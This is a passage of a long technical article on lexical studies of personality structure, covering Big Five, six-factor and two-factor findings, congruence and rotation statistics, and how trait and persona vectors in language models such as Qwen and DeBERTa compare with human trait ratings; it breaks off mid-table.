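A lexical study has six steps. A typical example is Saucier and Goldberg's 1996 study of English, which *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2022) describes and reanalyses.

1. **Choose the words.** Saucier and Goldberg took 435 adjectives that 25 raters, mostly students, found familiar.
2. **Collect ratings.** They gathered 507 self-ratings and 392 ratings of peers, on a scale from "extremely inaccurate" to "extremely accurate".
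3. **Correlate.** Each pair of words gets a correlation across the ratings, which makes 94,395 correlations for 435 words.
4. **Extract.** They used PCA and kept five components, which accounted for 22.4 per cent of the variance.
5. **Rotate.** They used varimax.
6. **Name.** The researcher reads the words with the largest loadings on each factor and picks a label.

The word lists go back to Allport and Odbert, who in 1936 extracted 17,954 person-describing words from an unabridged dictionary. Norman added 171 in 1967 and sorted the combined list into 15 categories. He classed 4,796 of the words as ambiguous, vague or loosely metaphorical and 3,606 as obscure.

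Early researchers couldn't factor-analyse hundreds of words, so they worked with short lists. Raymond Cattell condensed Allport and Odbert's trait words into a few dozen scales, and in 1961 Tupes and Christal found five recurring factors in several groups of people rated on such scales. Norman found the same five in 1963 with 20 scales, but he had picked four scales to represent each factor, so his study was unlikely to find any other number. Goldberg's 1990 work, with 587 adjectives, and the 1996 study, with 435, were harder tests because their lists were much longer and less closely tied to the five factors.

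Cutler and Condon reproduced the 1996 loadings exactly, apart from three apparent misprints. They also found that some of the five factors are more robust than others. When they kept only three components, these matched agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness from the five-factor solution, with congruences of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.94. Emotional stability and intellect appear only when researchers keep more components. Varimax rotation made these two look larger by moving about 15 per cent of the first component's variance to the third, fourth and fifth.

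### Six factors, three or two?

The same two factors were also hard to replicate in other languages. *Cross-Culturally Recurrent Personality Factors* (2005) summarises a comparison of six European studies in which conscientiousness replicated, but emotional stability and intellect often failed to form coherent factors. Extraversion and agreeableness often split in two. The fifth factor was about being critical and rebellious in Dutch, unconventional in Italian and honest in Hungarian, where the researchers labelled it "integrity". Zhou, Saucier and colleagues (2009) report that agreeableness also split in Korean and French.

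These splits led to a rival model. Ashton, Lee and colleagues (2004), in *A Six-Factor Structure of Personality-Descriptive Adjectives*, found similar six-factor solutions in Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Korean and Polish. The extra factor is honesty-humility, and some of the other factors also change in content. For example, anger and ill temper belong to agreeableness in this model rather than to the factor for anxiety and vulnerability.

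Saucier (2008) points out in *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies* that Ashton and colleagues included only studies that already showed the six-factor pattern, which weakens the support from their seven languages. Saucier also describes De Raad and colleagues' comparison of 13 studies, in which matched factors in the six-factor solutions had an average congruence of about 0.75. Earlier comparisons of five-factor solutions also gave about 0.75, so by that measure six factors replicate as well as five. Both figures fall below 0.85, the threshold for what psychologists call fair similarity.

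De Raad, Barelds and colleagues (2010), in *Only three factors of personality description are fully replicable across languages*, compared solutions with one to six factors across all 91 pairs of 14 sets of trait ratings from 12 languages. For each pair, they used only the words the two studies had in common and rotated one set of factors towards the other before computing congruence. They concluded that, on average, solutions with three factors replicate and solutions with more do not.

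Ashton and Lee objected to how Di Blas and her co-authors interpreted their congruence coefficients and to their inclusion of a study with a different six-factor structure. The team kept its conclusion in a 2010 reply, *Only three personality factors are fully replicable across languages*.

In *A Basic Bivariate Structure of Personality Attributes Evident Across Nine Languages* (2014), Saucier, Thalmayer and colleagues judged the same 14-study comparison more harshly, finding that no structure reached a truly acceptable congruence, though none did better than two factors. They tested two factors in Chinese, Korean, Filipino, Turkish, Greek, Polish, Hungarian, Maa (spoken by the Maasai) and Supyire Senoufo (spoken in West Africa). The samples ranged from 217 to 901 ratings, and the lists from 190 to 561 words.

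For each factor in each language, the researchers took the 50 words with the highest loadings, translated them into English and looked for translations that recurred. Twenty English words appeared in at least five languages, and 17 of the 20 loaded on the same factor every time. If each word had loaded on either factor at random, we would expect fewer than one of the 20 to be this consistent. Ten of the 17, including "honest", "kind" and "diligent", mark a factor the researchers call social self-regulation. The other seven, including "active", "brave" and (at the opposite end) "timid", mark dynamism.

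Even two factors may not be universal. In *Take 2 personality factors*, De Raad, Barelds and colleagues (2018) easily identified two factors in eleven sets of ratings, but how those factors related to the Big Five varied from set to set. The paper also cites a study by Singh, Misra and De Raad in which the two factors did not seem to appear.

Reports of two factors and reports of five conflict less than they seem to, because the solutions are partly nested and may describe the same data at different levels of detail. *One- Through Six-Component Solutions from Ratings on Familiar English Personality-Descriptive Adjectives* analyzes 559 people's self-ratings on 449 words. The one-component solution contrasts desirable with undesirable traits. The components in the two-component solution resemble social self-regulation and dynamism. The three-component solution contains affiliation, dynamism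 and order, much as in De Raad's later work, and emotional stability appears when a fourth component is added.

The eigenvalues help explain why agreement declines for later factors. *Big Two Supplemental Tables* lists the first four for the Polish self-ratings as 9.41, 7.98, 4.47 and 4.17. The gap after the second makes the plane of the first two factors fairly stable. The third and fourth eigenvalues are close together, so small changes in the data can mix the corresponding factors.

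Activation studies have shown a similar decline in replication from the first axis to later ones. Lu and colleagues' first role axis matched across all three of their models, but Gemma's third axis was nearly unrelated to the other models' third axes. Studies of trait words suggest that this decline is normal. A study that names five or ten axes therefore needs separate evidence for each, because a match on the first trait axis is weak support for the rest. Saucier and colleagues found that a single factor contrasting good with bad traits was also comparable across the languages they studied, so we should expect a desirable-to-undesirable axis to replicate most easily.

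### Villages and small samples

Most lexical studies used students or other educated people, but Saucier and colleagues' Maa and Senoufo data come mainly from rural people who couldn't read, so an interviewer asked the questions aloud. Each participant described someone they thought highly of, and most then described someone they thought less highly of.

Maa and Senoufo each gave two factors that the researchers matched to those in other languages, but the words that load most strongly show that the match is loose. In Maa, the dynamism factor runs from "depressed", "lame", "poverty" and "bewitchment" to "wealthiness", "healthy" and "brave". In Senoufo, it runs from "suffering" and "fatigue" to "luck", "peace" and "happiness". From these words alone, a reader might call the factor good fortune.

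The three- to seven-factor solutions for the two African languages did not match each other or earlier studies well. This fits a wider pattern, as Cutler and Condon list several exploratory studies that failed to recover the Big Five or similar models, particularly outside Western cultures. These include Gurven and colleagues' 2013 study of the Tsimane of Bolivia, and later work by Laajaj and colleagues and by Thalmayer and colleagues.

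Small samples could produce some of these failures by themselves. A standard approximation gives the expected match between a principal component estimated from N people and the true one:

cosine² ≈ [1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²] / [1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)]

Here γ is the number of words divided by N, and ℓ is the component's true eigenvalue. The fifth component in the American data accounted for about 2 per cent of the variance, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 4.2 in a list of 208 words. With the 110 Senoufo participants who described an admired person, the expected cosine is 0.71. Including the second group in the average, as Saucier and colleagues did, would raise it to about 0.82. A fifth factor as strong as the American one would therefore probably fall short of 0.85 in Senoufo.

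Sample size can't explain the failures in larger studies. The Greek data contain 901 self-ratings on 400 words, for which the same calculation gives 0.97, but Saucier and colleagues count Greek, Chinese and Hungarian among the languages that did not support the Big Five well. The factors found in Filipino, Polish, Turkish and Korean resemble the Big Five to varying degrees.

### What can the Big Five's defenders answer?

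The defenders' best evidence comes from Big Five questionnaires, which psychologists have translated into many languages. Saucier and colleagues accept that a large body of research shows considerable agreement across cultures in the dimensions these questionnaires produce.

Defenders can also attribute some of the lexical failures to the word lists. Three studies that found seven factors, in English, Spanish and Hebrew, picked words from a sample of dictionary pages. Saucier showed in 1997 that words describing people aren't spread evenly through a dictionary. Familiar ones cluster under beginnings such as "self-" and "un-", so page sampling misses many of them and picks up obscure words such as "rhadamanthine". A poor sample affects small factors first. When researchers used only words for lasting dispositions and sampled them well, the Big Five appeared in English, German and Czech, and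 four of the five appeared in Dutch, Italian and Hungarian.

A shared model is also useful in practice because it lets researchers combine results on health, work and relationships. Cutler and Condon report that pragmatists on both sides prefer the current models, despite their faults, to the earlier lack of consensus.

Critics reply that a translated questionnaire imposes the structure of the original. Ten questions about talking, parties and meeting people will probably correlate in most places, and a factor analysis will then return something like extraversion, even if speakers of the other language would not have drawn the same distinctions unprompted. Saucier, Georgiades and colleagues (2005), who carried out the Greek study, add that "any of a number of structures might be robust" when researchers translate the items and then rotate the results towards the expected factors.

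The questionnaire and lexical results are compatible because they test different claims. The questionnaires support the Big Five as a usable set of measurements in many countries. The lexical studies count against the stronger claim that the trait words of any language fall into these five groups even when researchers don't choose the words to fit them.

The same distinction applies to language models. The Qwen3.5-4B adapter project took most of its traits from Goldberg's list of Big Five markers, so training a model on them is closer to giving it a translated questionnaire than to running a lexical study. Five recognisable factors would show that the model relates these words to one another much as people do, but would be poor evidence that five is the natural number of trait dimensions in the model.

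### Which words enter the analysis?

Saucier's 1997 study shows most clearly that the choice of words affects the factors. He started with about 3,400 adjectives and had students and local residents rate how often people use them to describe someone. For the 500 most familiar words that suited the task, he collected 700 self-ratings and 201 ratings of acquaintances. Fifteen judges had sorted the words into dispositions ("stubborn"), temporary states ("exhausted"), social evaluations ("admirable") and physical appearance ("skinny").

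He could then factor-analyse the same people's ratings four times, with four selections of words. One of his tests compared the factors from self-ratings with those from ratings of acquaintances. The average congruences were:

| Words analysed | Three factors | Five factors | Seven factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 455, without physical terms | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 252 dispositions, broadly defined | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
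| 239 dispositions and states | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

By this table's standards, five factors replicate well only when the word list leaves out most evaluative and physical terms. With the wider lists, seven factors replicate better than five. The two extra factors are attractiveness and one for insults such as "evil", "corrupt" and "good-for-nothing". The three-factor solutions hardly depend on the list. Within each group of raters, three-factor solutions from different lists correlated at 0.95 or higher.

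Saucier (2008) found the same dependence on word selection across languages. Eight lexical studies had used wide selections of words, two in English and one each in Chinese, Filipino, Greek, Hebrew, Spanish and Turkish, and none of them replicated the Big Five.

Some researchers exclude evaluative words such as "evil" because almost nobody describes a friend that way. Nearly all the answers therefore fall at one end of the scale, and words with that pattern can correlate for statistical reasons alone. "Homeless" and "blind" also loaded on Saucier's insult factor, presumably because few people in the sample were homeless or blind. But words such as "wicked" do describe how people behave, and leaving them out partly determines which factors the analysis finds.

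Persona-vector studies examine evil more often than any other trait. The word lists behind the Big Five mostly exclude words like "evil", so there is no reason to expect an evil vector to align with one of the five factors, or to consider it a failure if it doesn't.

A different problem with lists that a language model helps to write, such as Lu and colleagues' 275 roles, is that they are not drawn from a defined population, and asking the model again for a varied list might shift the balance between kinds of trait. A lexical researcher can state the population of words, the rule for choosing among them and how often other judges would choose the same ones. In Saucier's study, students and residents agreed on more than 80 per cent of the top 500.

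Activation researchers could easily adopt Saucier's design. They would extract a vector for each of several hundred familiar words once, then repeat the PCA on dispositions only, on dispositions and states, and on all the words. An axis that appears in all three analyses is much more likely to be a property of the model than one that appears with a single list.

### Centring each rater's answers

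Some people give high ratings to almost everything. Suppose one rater gives "kind" a 6, "unkind" a 4, "diligent" a 6 and "lazy" a 4, while another gives the same words 4, 2, 4 and 2. The rater who scores "kind" higher also scores "unkind" higher, although both raters described someone kind and diligent. If we subtract each rater's average, both sets of ratings become 1, −1, 1 and −1.

Ipsatizing ratings means subtracting each rater's mean, and psychologists usually also divide by the rater's standard deviation. Saucier and colleagues ipsatized the data in their nine-language study because this may give slightly clearer factors with opposites at the two ends. They got similar results from the original data.

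Subtracting each rater's mean makes that rater's scores add up to zero, so a high score on one word has to come with lower scores on others. If all the words have the same variance, the average correlation between p words is exactly −1/(p − 1). This is negligible for 500 words, at −0.002, but it is −0.11 for ten. If the list has many more good words than bad ones, the subtraction can also remove part of the real difference between well-liked and disliked people.

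Activation studies do nearly the same thing as ipsatizing when they subtract the average trait vector. In a table with traits as columns and residual stream coordinates as rows, each coordinate takes the place of a rater. The subtraction removes each coordinate's mean over the traits, just as ipsatizing removes each rater's mean, but it doesn't include ipsatizing's second step of dividing by the standard deviation.

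Removing the average made little difference in the nine-language study. It mattered much more for the Qwen adapters, whose weight updates can be arranged in the same kind of table, and leaving the average in weakened the matches to all five factors. Lexical researchers often report results with and without the average removed. Activation papers should too, especially when the word list is short or has more words at one pole than at the other.

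### How close is close enough?

The usual cut-offs for congruence, 0.85 and 0.95, come from Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge (2006), who based them on whether people experienced in factor analysis judged pairs of factors to be alike. The cut-offs therefore indicate when two columns of loadings are similar enough to interpret the same way. They aren't significance levels, and they don't adjust for the number of words in the columns or the noise in the loadings.

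No entry in Saucier's table reaches 0.85. His raters used the same language and the same words, yet he found at most 0.76 between self-ratings and ratings of acquaintances. Some of the shortfall must be sampling error, because the sample had only 201 acquaintances, and some may reflect a real difference between how people see themselves and how they see others. A congruence of 0.75 between Hungarian and Korean looks better compared with Saucier's results than with the conventional threshold.

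The threshold for a high value also depends on the values chance would produce. For two unrelated vectors whose entries are positive and negative at random, the cosine has a standard deviation of about 1/√p, where p is the number of entries. In Qwen 2.5-7B, which has 3,584 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.017, so a cosine of 0.10 is six standard deviations from zero. With 20 trait words, the standard deviation is 0.22, so a congruence of 0.40 could easily arise by chance.

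Columns in which all the loadings have the same sign behave quite differently. Suppose four desirable words have these loadings on a factor in two samples:

| Word | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Diligent | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Warm | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Organised | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The congruence is 1.34/1.54, or 0.87, which counts as fair similarity. But the words with the highest loadings in one sample have the lowest in the other, and the correlation between the two columns is −1. Using more words doesn't solve the problem, because if every loading were a random number between 0.3 and 0.9, the expected congruence would be about 0.92 for any number of words.

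So the 0.85 convention can be too strict or too lenient. Two teams that each used 100 pairs of texts for a noisy trait (r = 25 in the earlier formula) would get vectors with a cosine of only 0.80, below the cutoff, even if both were sampling the same direction.

A replication score is easier to interpret when the study also reports two other numbers. One is the agreement between independent halves of its own data, which is roughly the highest score a perfect replication could get. The other is the agreement between different traits under the same procedure, which shows how high a failed replication could score. If the halves agree at 0.65, a cosine of 0.6 is a strong result when different traits agree at 0.1, but a weak one when they agree at 0.55.

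### Why rotating to a target flatters the match

De Raad and colleagues used a Procrustes rotation to align one language's factors with another's before comparing them, because two studies can find the same space but place its axes differently.

Comparing factors after rotating them towards a target doesn't test whether they have the same axes. *A Hierarchical Analysis of 1,710 English Personality-Descriptive Adjectives* found five factors that resembled the Big Five, except that agreeableness and emotional stability appeared in rotated versions. Rotating those factors towards the standard Big Five could remove this difference. A high congruence after rotation therefore supports the claim that two languages share a space of traits, but not that agreeableness is a natural axis in both.

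Rotation also raises the score of pure noise. Between k random factors and k target factors there are k² cosines, each with an average square of 1/p. Rotation can't change the sum of these squares, but it can gather them onto the k matched pairs, which lifts the average matched congruence to somewhat below √(k/p). For five factors the approximate values are:

| Words in common | Random factors, no rotation | Random factors, after rotation |
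|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 435 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The middle column gives the average absolute cosine. In the comparisons of 13 studies that Saucier describes, typically only about 30 per cent of one study's words had a counterpart in the other study. A list of 400 words would then leave about 120 to compare, and with that many words six random factors would average roughly 0.19 after rotation. The observed 0.75 is far higher, so noise can't explain the agreement between languages.

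A shared good-to-bad dimension could explain more of it. For example, a set of loadings for 100 words, 20 for each of the Big Five, might have one factor that separates all the good words from all the bad ones and four factors of noise. Rotating these loadings towards the Big Five would give an average congruence of about 0.33, compared with 0.19 for noise alone, even though the loadings contain no information that distinguishes one good trait from another.

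A random-target control should therefore preserve the difference between desirable and undesirable traits. The researcher shuffles the trait names separately within the desirable and undesirable words, rotates the factors towards each shuffled target, and records how well they match. If the factors match the real Big Five target no better than they match most of the shuffled ones, the model has probably separated desirable traits from undesirable ones and little else.

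The Qwen adapter project includes a rougher version of this control. The factors from adapters trained under the wrong trait names matched the Big Five at 0.24 at best, compared with 0.41 to 0.68 for the correctly labelled ones. Swapping data only between traits at the same pole would show how much of this gap comes from the distinctions between the five factors.

Comparisons between models need the same care. Predicting one of Gemma's role axes from ten of Qwen's would be a rotation towards a target. With 275 roles, the prediction would correlate with the Gemma axis at about 0.19 even if that axis were unrelated to Qwen's.

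## Do language models reproduce the human structure of trait words, and what would that show?

People's ratings of "kind" and "warm" may rise and fall together because kind people really are warmer than others, or because raters believe the two traits go together and infer one from the other. Psychologists argued about this for decades. The same question arises when a language model's trait directions are arranged like human ratings.

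### Ratings of strangers

In 1966, Passini and Norman had students rate classmates they had met less than 15 minutes earlier and hadn't spoken to. Factor analysis of the ratings gave much the same five factors that Norman had found when people rated others they knew well. The raters could hardly have known whether these strangers were conscientious or emotionally stable, so the correlations must have come largely from their own ideas about which traits go together.

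A small example shows how this can happen. Two raters each score four strangers on two words:

| Stranger | Rater 1: kind | Rater 1: warm | Rater 2: kind | Rater 2: warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each rater's scores for "kind" and "warm" correlate perfectly, so a factor analysis would find a clear factor. But the two raters' scores for "kind" have a correlation of 0, so at most one rater can have judged the strangers accurately.

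Shweder and D'Andrade developed this concern into the systematic distortion hypothesis. *Personality Traits* (Romer and Revelle, 1984) summarises it as the claim that correlations in ratings made from memory depend more on how similar the behaviours are in meaning than on how often they occur together. Shweder and D'Andrade compared such ratings with records made as the behaviour occurred and with judgements of similarity in meaning, and concluded that personality traits are largely a fiction.

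Romer and Revelle replied that observing behaviour, like recalling it, necessarily involves meaning. For example, an observer who records a remark as "criticises" rather than "advises" has already used the meanings of those words. On this view, records made on the spot aren't a neutral standard for judging memory.

Semin and Greenslade, in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, argued for a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which similarity in meaning distorts ratings on trait adjectives but not on verbs for specific behaviours. If they are right, the problem affects the words that lexical studies use.

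McCrae and Costa say one of the strongest arguments for the five-factor model is that the factors appear in both self-reports and ratings by others. By itself this doesn't refute the hypothesis, because people share a language and may apply the same assumptions to themselves and to others. Agreement between raters about individuals is better evidence. A rater can't work out from the meanings of words which of two classmates is more organised, so if several raters independently pick the same one, they have probably noticed something about that person.

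Ratings can therefore be accurate about individuals even if raters' concepts shape the factors. We can't tell from the correlations among trait words alone how much of the factor structure comes from the people being rated and how much comes from the raters' concepts.

### Trait structure without raters

Cutler and Condon took the correlations from DeBERTa, a language model that fills gaps in text, instead of from raters. For each of Saucier and Goldberg's 435 adjectives, they gave the model a sentence in which people close to the speaker describe the speaker's personality with that adjective and two missing words. They averaged the model's vectors at the two gaps, which gave 1,024 numbers per adjective, and treated each number as one rater's score.

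Before rotation, the first three components matched those in the human ratings with congruences of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. Combining eight sentences raised the congruences to 0.93, 0.83 and 0.81. The components resemble affiliation, dynamism and order, the three factors that De Raad and colleagues found to replicate across languages. Emotional stability and intellect did not appear as separate components in any of the 18 models tested.

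The first three components also stayed similar across word lists of very different sizes, from 83 common adjectives to 17,913 terms from Allport and Odbert's list. The choice of model mattered more. A model trained to detect toxic comments gave only one clear component, and a model trained on health records matched the other models poorly after the first component. When Cutler and Condon gave a multilingual model the adjectives in English and Spanish together, the first component separated the two languages.

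Cutler and Condon conclude that most of what raters share is the meaning of the words. They distinguish this from Shweder and D'Andrade's claim. According to the lexical hypothesis, language records real differences between people, so ratings and word meanings should have the same structure. Cutler and Condon suspect that much of the apparent noise around this structure in human ratings is individual personality.

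The match is compatible with either view. Writers will connect the words "kind" and "warm" whether they have noticed that kind people tend to be warm or merely assume it, so a model trained on their texts would learn the same association in both cases.

### Why one study found five factors and another found none

In *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) reported finding all five factors in newer models. They gave Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral models 208 personal stories and measured the probability the models assigned to each of Goldberg's 100 markers as a description of the story's author. They applied singular value decomposition to the log-probabilities. The first five dimensions accounted for 74.3 per cent of the variance, and the researchers matched each to a different Big Five trait.

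But GPT-4 had written the stories from instructions that specified one pole of each Big Five trait and covered all 32 combinations, so the stories differed in five main ways by design. The adjectives also consisted of 20 markers for each of these five traits. Stories written to vary in only three traits would probably have produced three large dimensions.

The experiment shows that the models can infer traits from stories that don't name them. The sign of a story's score on the matching dimension gave the correct pole for 90 per cent of extraversion stories and 73 per cent of neuroticism stories. However, the dimensions mix markers of different traits. The word with the largest loading on the extraversion dimension is "careless", a marker of low conscientiousness. None of the ten leading words at one end of the openness dimension is an openness marker.

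In *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025) clustered 2,818 adjectives and didn't find the Big Five. They turned each adjective into a vector with a sentence-embedding model trained further on personality texts, then sorted the vectors into six clusters by k-means, which assigns each word to the cluster with the nearest average.

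The most cohesive cluster included "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent" and "unintelligent", all of which have a negative prefix as well as a negative meaning. Bouguettaya and Stuart also counted how often words from each cluster appeared in a million Reddit comments. In most communities, a single cluster accounted for more than 83 per cent of the adjectives. Fifty standard Big Five adjectives distinguished the communities better than the clusters did.

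The word lists could explain much of the difference from Suh and colleagues' result. Goldberg selected his markers because each belongs mainly to one factor, whereas a list of 2,818 adjectives also contains words that blend several traits and words for appearance or ability. Suppose trait words are spread evenly around a circle, with kindness on one axis and diligence on the other. If a researcher keeps only the words close to the axes, they form four separate groups: kind, unkind, diligent and lazy. If the researcher keeps all the words, the circle has no gaps, and k-means has to divide it at arbitrary points.

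The word list can't be the whole explanation, because Cutler and Condon recovered three components from a list six times as long. They also used a different method, PCA, which can place "kind" and "unkind" at opposite ends of one axis. The k-means method used by Bouguettaya and Stuart has no axes, so it must put the two words in the same cluster or in different ones. Their six clusters could therefore be the opposite ends of three axes. Bouguettaya and Stuart acknowledge that k-means may be unsuited to personality, although other clustering methods and embedding models gave them similar results. Running both PCA and k-means on both lists would separate the effect of the words from that of the method.

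### Trait directions compared with ratings of fictional characters

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026), a September preprint, compares human ratings with trait directions in the activations of one model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. It covers 385 two-pole scales, such as joyful to miserable.

The human data come from an online quiz in which about 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters. After filtering, 2,000 characters remained, with a median of 26 ratings per character on each scale. Geng and colleagues represented each scale by the characters' average ratings on it and correlated every pair of scales. Two scales correlate strongly if the same characters score high on both.

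For the model, they used a variant of the persona-vector recipe. For each pole of a scale, they took the five characters with the most extreme human ratings and told Qwen to be each of them, "known for being" the trait in question. Qwen answered ten scenarios three times as each character, for a total of 150 answers per pole. GPT-4.1-mini filtered the answers, and the researchers took the difference in means between the two poles at layer 20.

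Four people checked 100 answers. Of the answers the filter kept, they judged that 79 per cent showed the intended pole, 15 per cent were ambiguous and 6 per cent showed the opposite pole.

### How the Mantel test works

The human ratings and the model each provide a 385 by 385 table of correlations between scales. The Mantel test measures how similar two such tables are. It lists every pair of traits once, with the human correlation in one column and the model's in the other, then correlates the columns. Here is an example with four traits:

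| Pair | Human ratings | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Kind and warm | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Kind and diligent | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Kind and tidy | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Warm and diligent | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Warm and tidy | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Diligent and tidy | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The Mantel correlation is 0.96. The six pairs of traits aren't independent, as an ordinary significance test would assume, because each trait appears in three of them. The Mantel test accounts for this by shuffling the trait names in one table many times and recalculating the correlation each time. For example, if "warm" and "diligent" swap places in the model's table, the correlation falls to −0.34. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation of at least 0.96.

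Across the 73,920 pairs formed by 385 scales, Geng and colleagues found a Mantel correlation of 0.765, and none of 10,000 shuffles produced a correlation close to that. This rules out chance, but a model that encoded little more than which traits are desirable would also pass the test.

A correlation of 0.765 means that the model's table accounts for about 59 per cent of the variance in the human one. Noise in the human ratings can't explain why the correlation isn't higher, because when Geng and colleagues split the raters into random halves, the two halves' tables had a Mantel correlation of 0.998.

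The model's vectors are less reliable. Vectors for the same trait built from different pairs of characters had a median correlation of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for vectors of different traits. If two vectors each averaged five new pairs of characters, the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how averaging raises agreement, gives a correlation of about 0.88 (5 × 0.595 / (1 + 4 × 0.595)). The correlation would probably be lower with new scenarios, because all the vectors for a trait used the same ten scenarios.

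### Synonyms and the difference between good and bad

Some of the match could come from synonyms, because any model that treats "cheery" and "joyful" as similar will reproduce a high human correlation between them. Geng and colleagues linked all scales whose human correlation was at least 0.8 in absolute value, then removed every pair of scales connected by these links, either directly or through other scales. This lowered the Mantel correlation only to 0.708.

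This control removed 15,297 pairs, about a fifth of the total. At least one chain must have connected more than 80 scales to produce that many, and those scales can't all be synonyms. They were more likely connected because raters gave many different good qualities to characters they admired and many different bad ones to villains.

That pattern could raise the Mantel correlation considerably. Suppose the desirable poles of any two scales correlate at 0.3 on average in human ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across pairs. Some scales list the desirable pole first and others list it second, and a pair that lists them in opposite orders has its correlation reversed. A model that knew only which pole of each scale was desirable would predict the signs of these correlations and nothing else. If both orders were equally common, its Mantel correlation would be

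0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.71

The real figures may differ, but the example shows that a high Mantel correlation needn't reflect detailed knowledge of traits. Geng and colleagues found that removing the model's first principal component left a correlation of 0.614, so the match doesn't depend on that axis alone. But the second axis also has a good end and a bad end. A stricter test would put the desirable pole first on every scale before recalculating the Mantel correlation, so that a model couldn't match the human structure just by telling good from bad.

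The match varied widely between scales. For each scale, Geng and colleagues correlated its row in the human table with its row in the model's table. The median correlation was 0.80, and the highest was 0.92, for empath to psychopath. The lowest included −0.14 for activist to nonpartisan and 0.10 for Coke to Pepsi. Raters gave most characters middling scores on many of the poorly matched scales, so those scales contain little information about how characters differ.

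### Two main axes

In a PCA of the 385 trait vectors, the first axis explains 37 per cent of the variance and the second explains 22 per cent. The first separates opposites such as knowledgeable and ignorant, diligent and lazy, and precise and vague. The second separates warm from cold, kind from cruel and joyful from miserable. Geng and colleagues identify these axes with the intellectual and social dimensions that Rosenberg and colleagues found in 1968, when they analysed people's judgements about which traits go together.

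The third axis accounts for less than 10 per cent, so the first two stand out. The choice of pole for each scale matters little here, because the vectors almost cancel when averaged. However, the axes were identified by reading the scales with the largest loadings. A congruence coefficient between these axes and the main axes of the human ratings, on the same 385 scales, would be stronger evidence.

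The order of the axes also differs between studies. Cutler and Condon's first component was affiliation, whereas warmth came second in Geng and colleagues' data. The two studies used different words, models and methods, and any of these differences could affect which axis has more variance.

### How much do the character names leak?

Geng and colleagues used character names partly because Qwen often wouldn't act out harmful traits when given only the trait word. With the trait word alone, Qwen gave too few usable answers on 18 of the 54 scales that had a harmful pole. With both the name and the trait, it gave enough on all 54. But they chose the characters using the same human ratings that they later compared with the model, so the choice of characters could have introduced information about the human correlations into the trait vectors.

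The model's table would partly match the human one even if the model contained no information about traits, because the researchers used the human ratings to build it. For example, the model might represent each character by an unrelated vector of the same length. The vector for a scale would be the average of five character vectors minus the average of five others. If people rate the same characters as both kind and warm, those two scales might share three characters at the high end and two at the low end. Their vectors would then have a cosine of 5/10, or 0.5, while scales with no characters in common would have a cosine of 0.

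Some scales did share characters. The 385 scales had 3,850 places for characters, but only 877 different characters filled them. Even if each character were used equally often, two scales would share a character in at least 6,500 cases, or about one for every 11 pairs of scales. Uneven use would increase that number. The overlap would also occur mainly between strongly related scales, which have a large influence on the Mantel correlation.

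Geng and colleagues tested three kinds of prompt on the 220 scales for which all of them worked:

| Prompt | Mantel correlation |
|---|---|
| Trait word only | 0.635 |
| Character name only | 0.707 |
| Character name and trait word | 0.775 |

The figure of 0.635 doesn't depend on the choice of characters, so leakage can't explain most of the match. But names alone matched the human ratings better than trait words alone did. In the names-only condition, Qwen's instructions didn't mention the trait, which entered only through the choice of characters, the scenarios written for that scale and the filter on the answers.

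The gap of 0.14 between the first and last rows can't be attributed to leakage alone. Adding a name may also make the role-play clearer and the vector less noisy, which would improve the match without any leakage. The 220 scales also leave out many harmful traits, because those often failed with the trait word alone. Building each scale's vector from characters that no other scale uses would remove the direct overlap. Similar characters could still carry some of the human structure, so another test could use invented characters with no ratings.

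### Can the directions recognise a character from dialogue?

Geng and colleagues also tested the trait vectors on lines spoken by 256 characters who weren't used to build them. They averaged Qwen's activations over each character's lines from Wikiquote and correlated the average with every trait vector. They then compared the resulting profile of 385 scores with human ratings of the same character.

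The median correlation was 0.328 across all 385 scales, and 95 per cent of characters had a positive correlation. The median was 0.403 on the 195 scales where the model had already matched the human ratings best, but this is a less fair figure because of that selection. The best examples were much higher, such as 0.77 for Michael Corleone from *The Godfather* on those 195 scales.

When the method failed, it often described how a character talks rather than what the character is like. For example, it described Little John in *Robin Hood* as cold and selfish because his lines are blunt, although people rate him as a warm companion.

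Shuffling the names of the scales never produced a median as high as the real one. This shows that the profiles contain information about the scales, but not that they distinguish one character from another. If film dialogue in general scores high on "dramatic" and people rate most fictional characters as dramatic, every character's profile will partly match the ratings. Shuffling the characters, so that Corleone's lines are compared with the ratings of Little John, would show how much of the 0.328 depends on pairing each character with their own ratings.

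### Does the model add anything to its text?

A trait vector is an average of activations over text that a model has written or read. That text may already have the human structure, in which case a much simpler model could extract it. An earlier experiment tested this directly, according to the persona-curvature wiki, the unreviewed record of the project behind the 134-trait study.

The project trained 100 adapters on Qwen2.5-3B, one for each of Goldberg's markers. A larger language model had written 214 pairs of preferred and rejected answers for each trait. The researchers then ran the same answers through a small, general-purpose sentence-embedding model. For each trait, they subtracted the average vector of the rejected answers from that of the preferred ones. Finally, they factor-analysed the adapters and the text vectors in the same way and compared both with the Big Five:

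| Factor | Congruence from adapters | Congruence from text |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Agreeableness | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Emotional stability | 0.70 | 0.59 |
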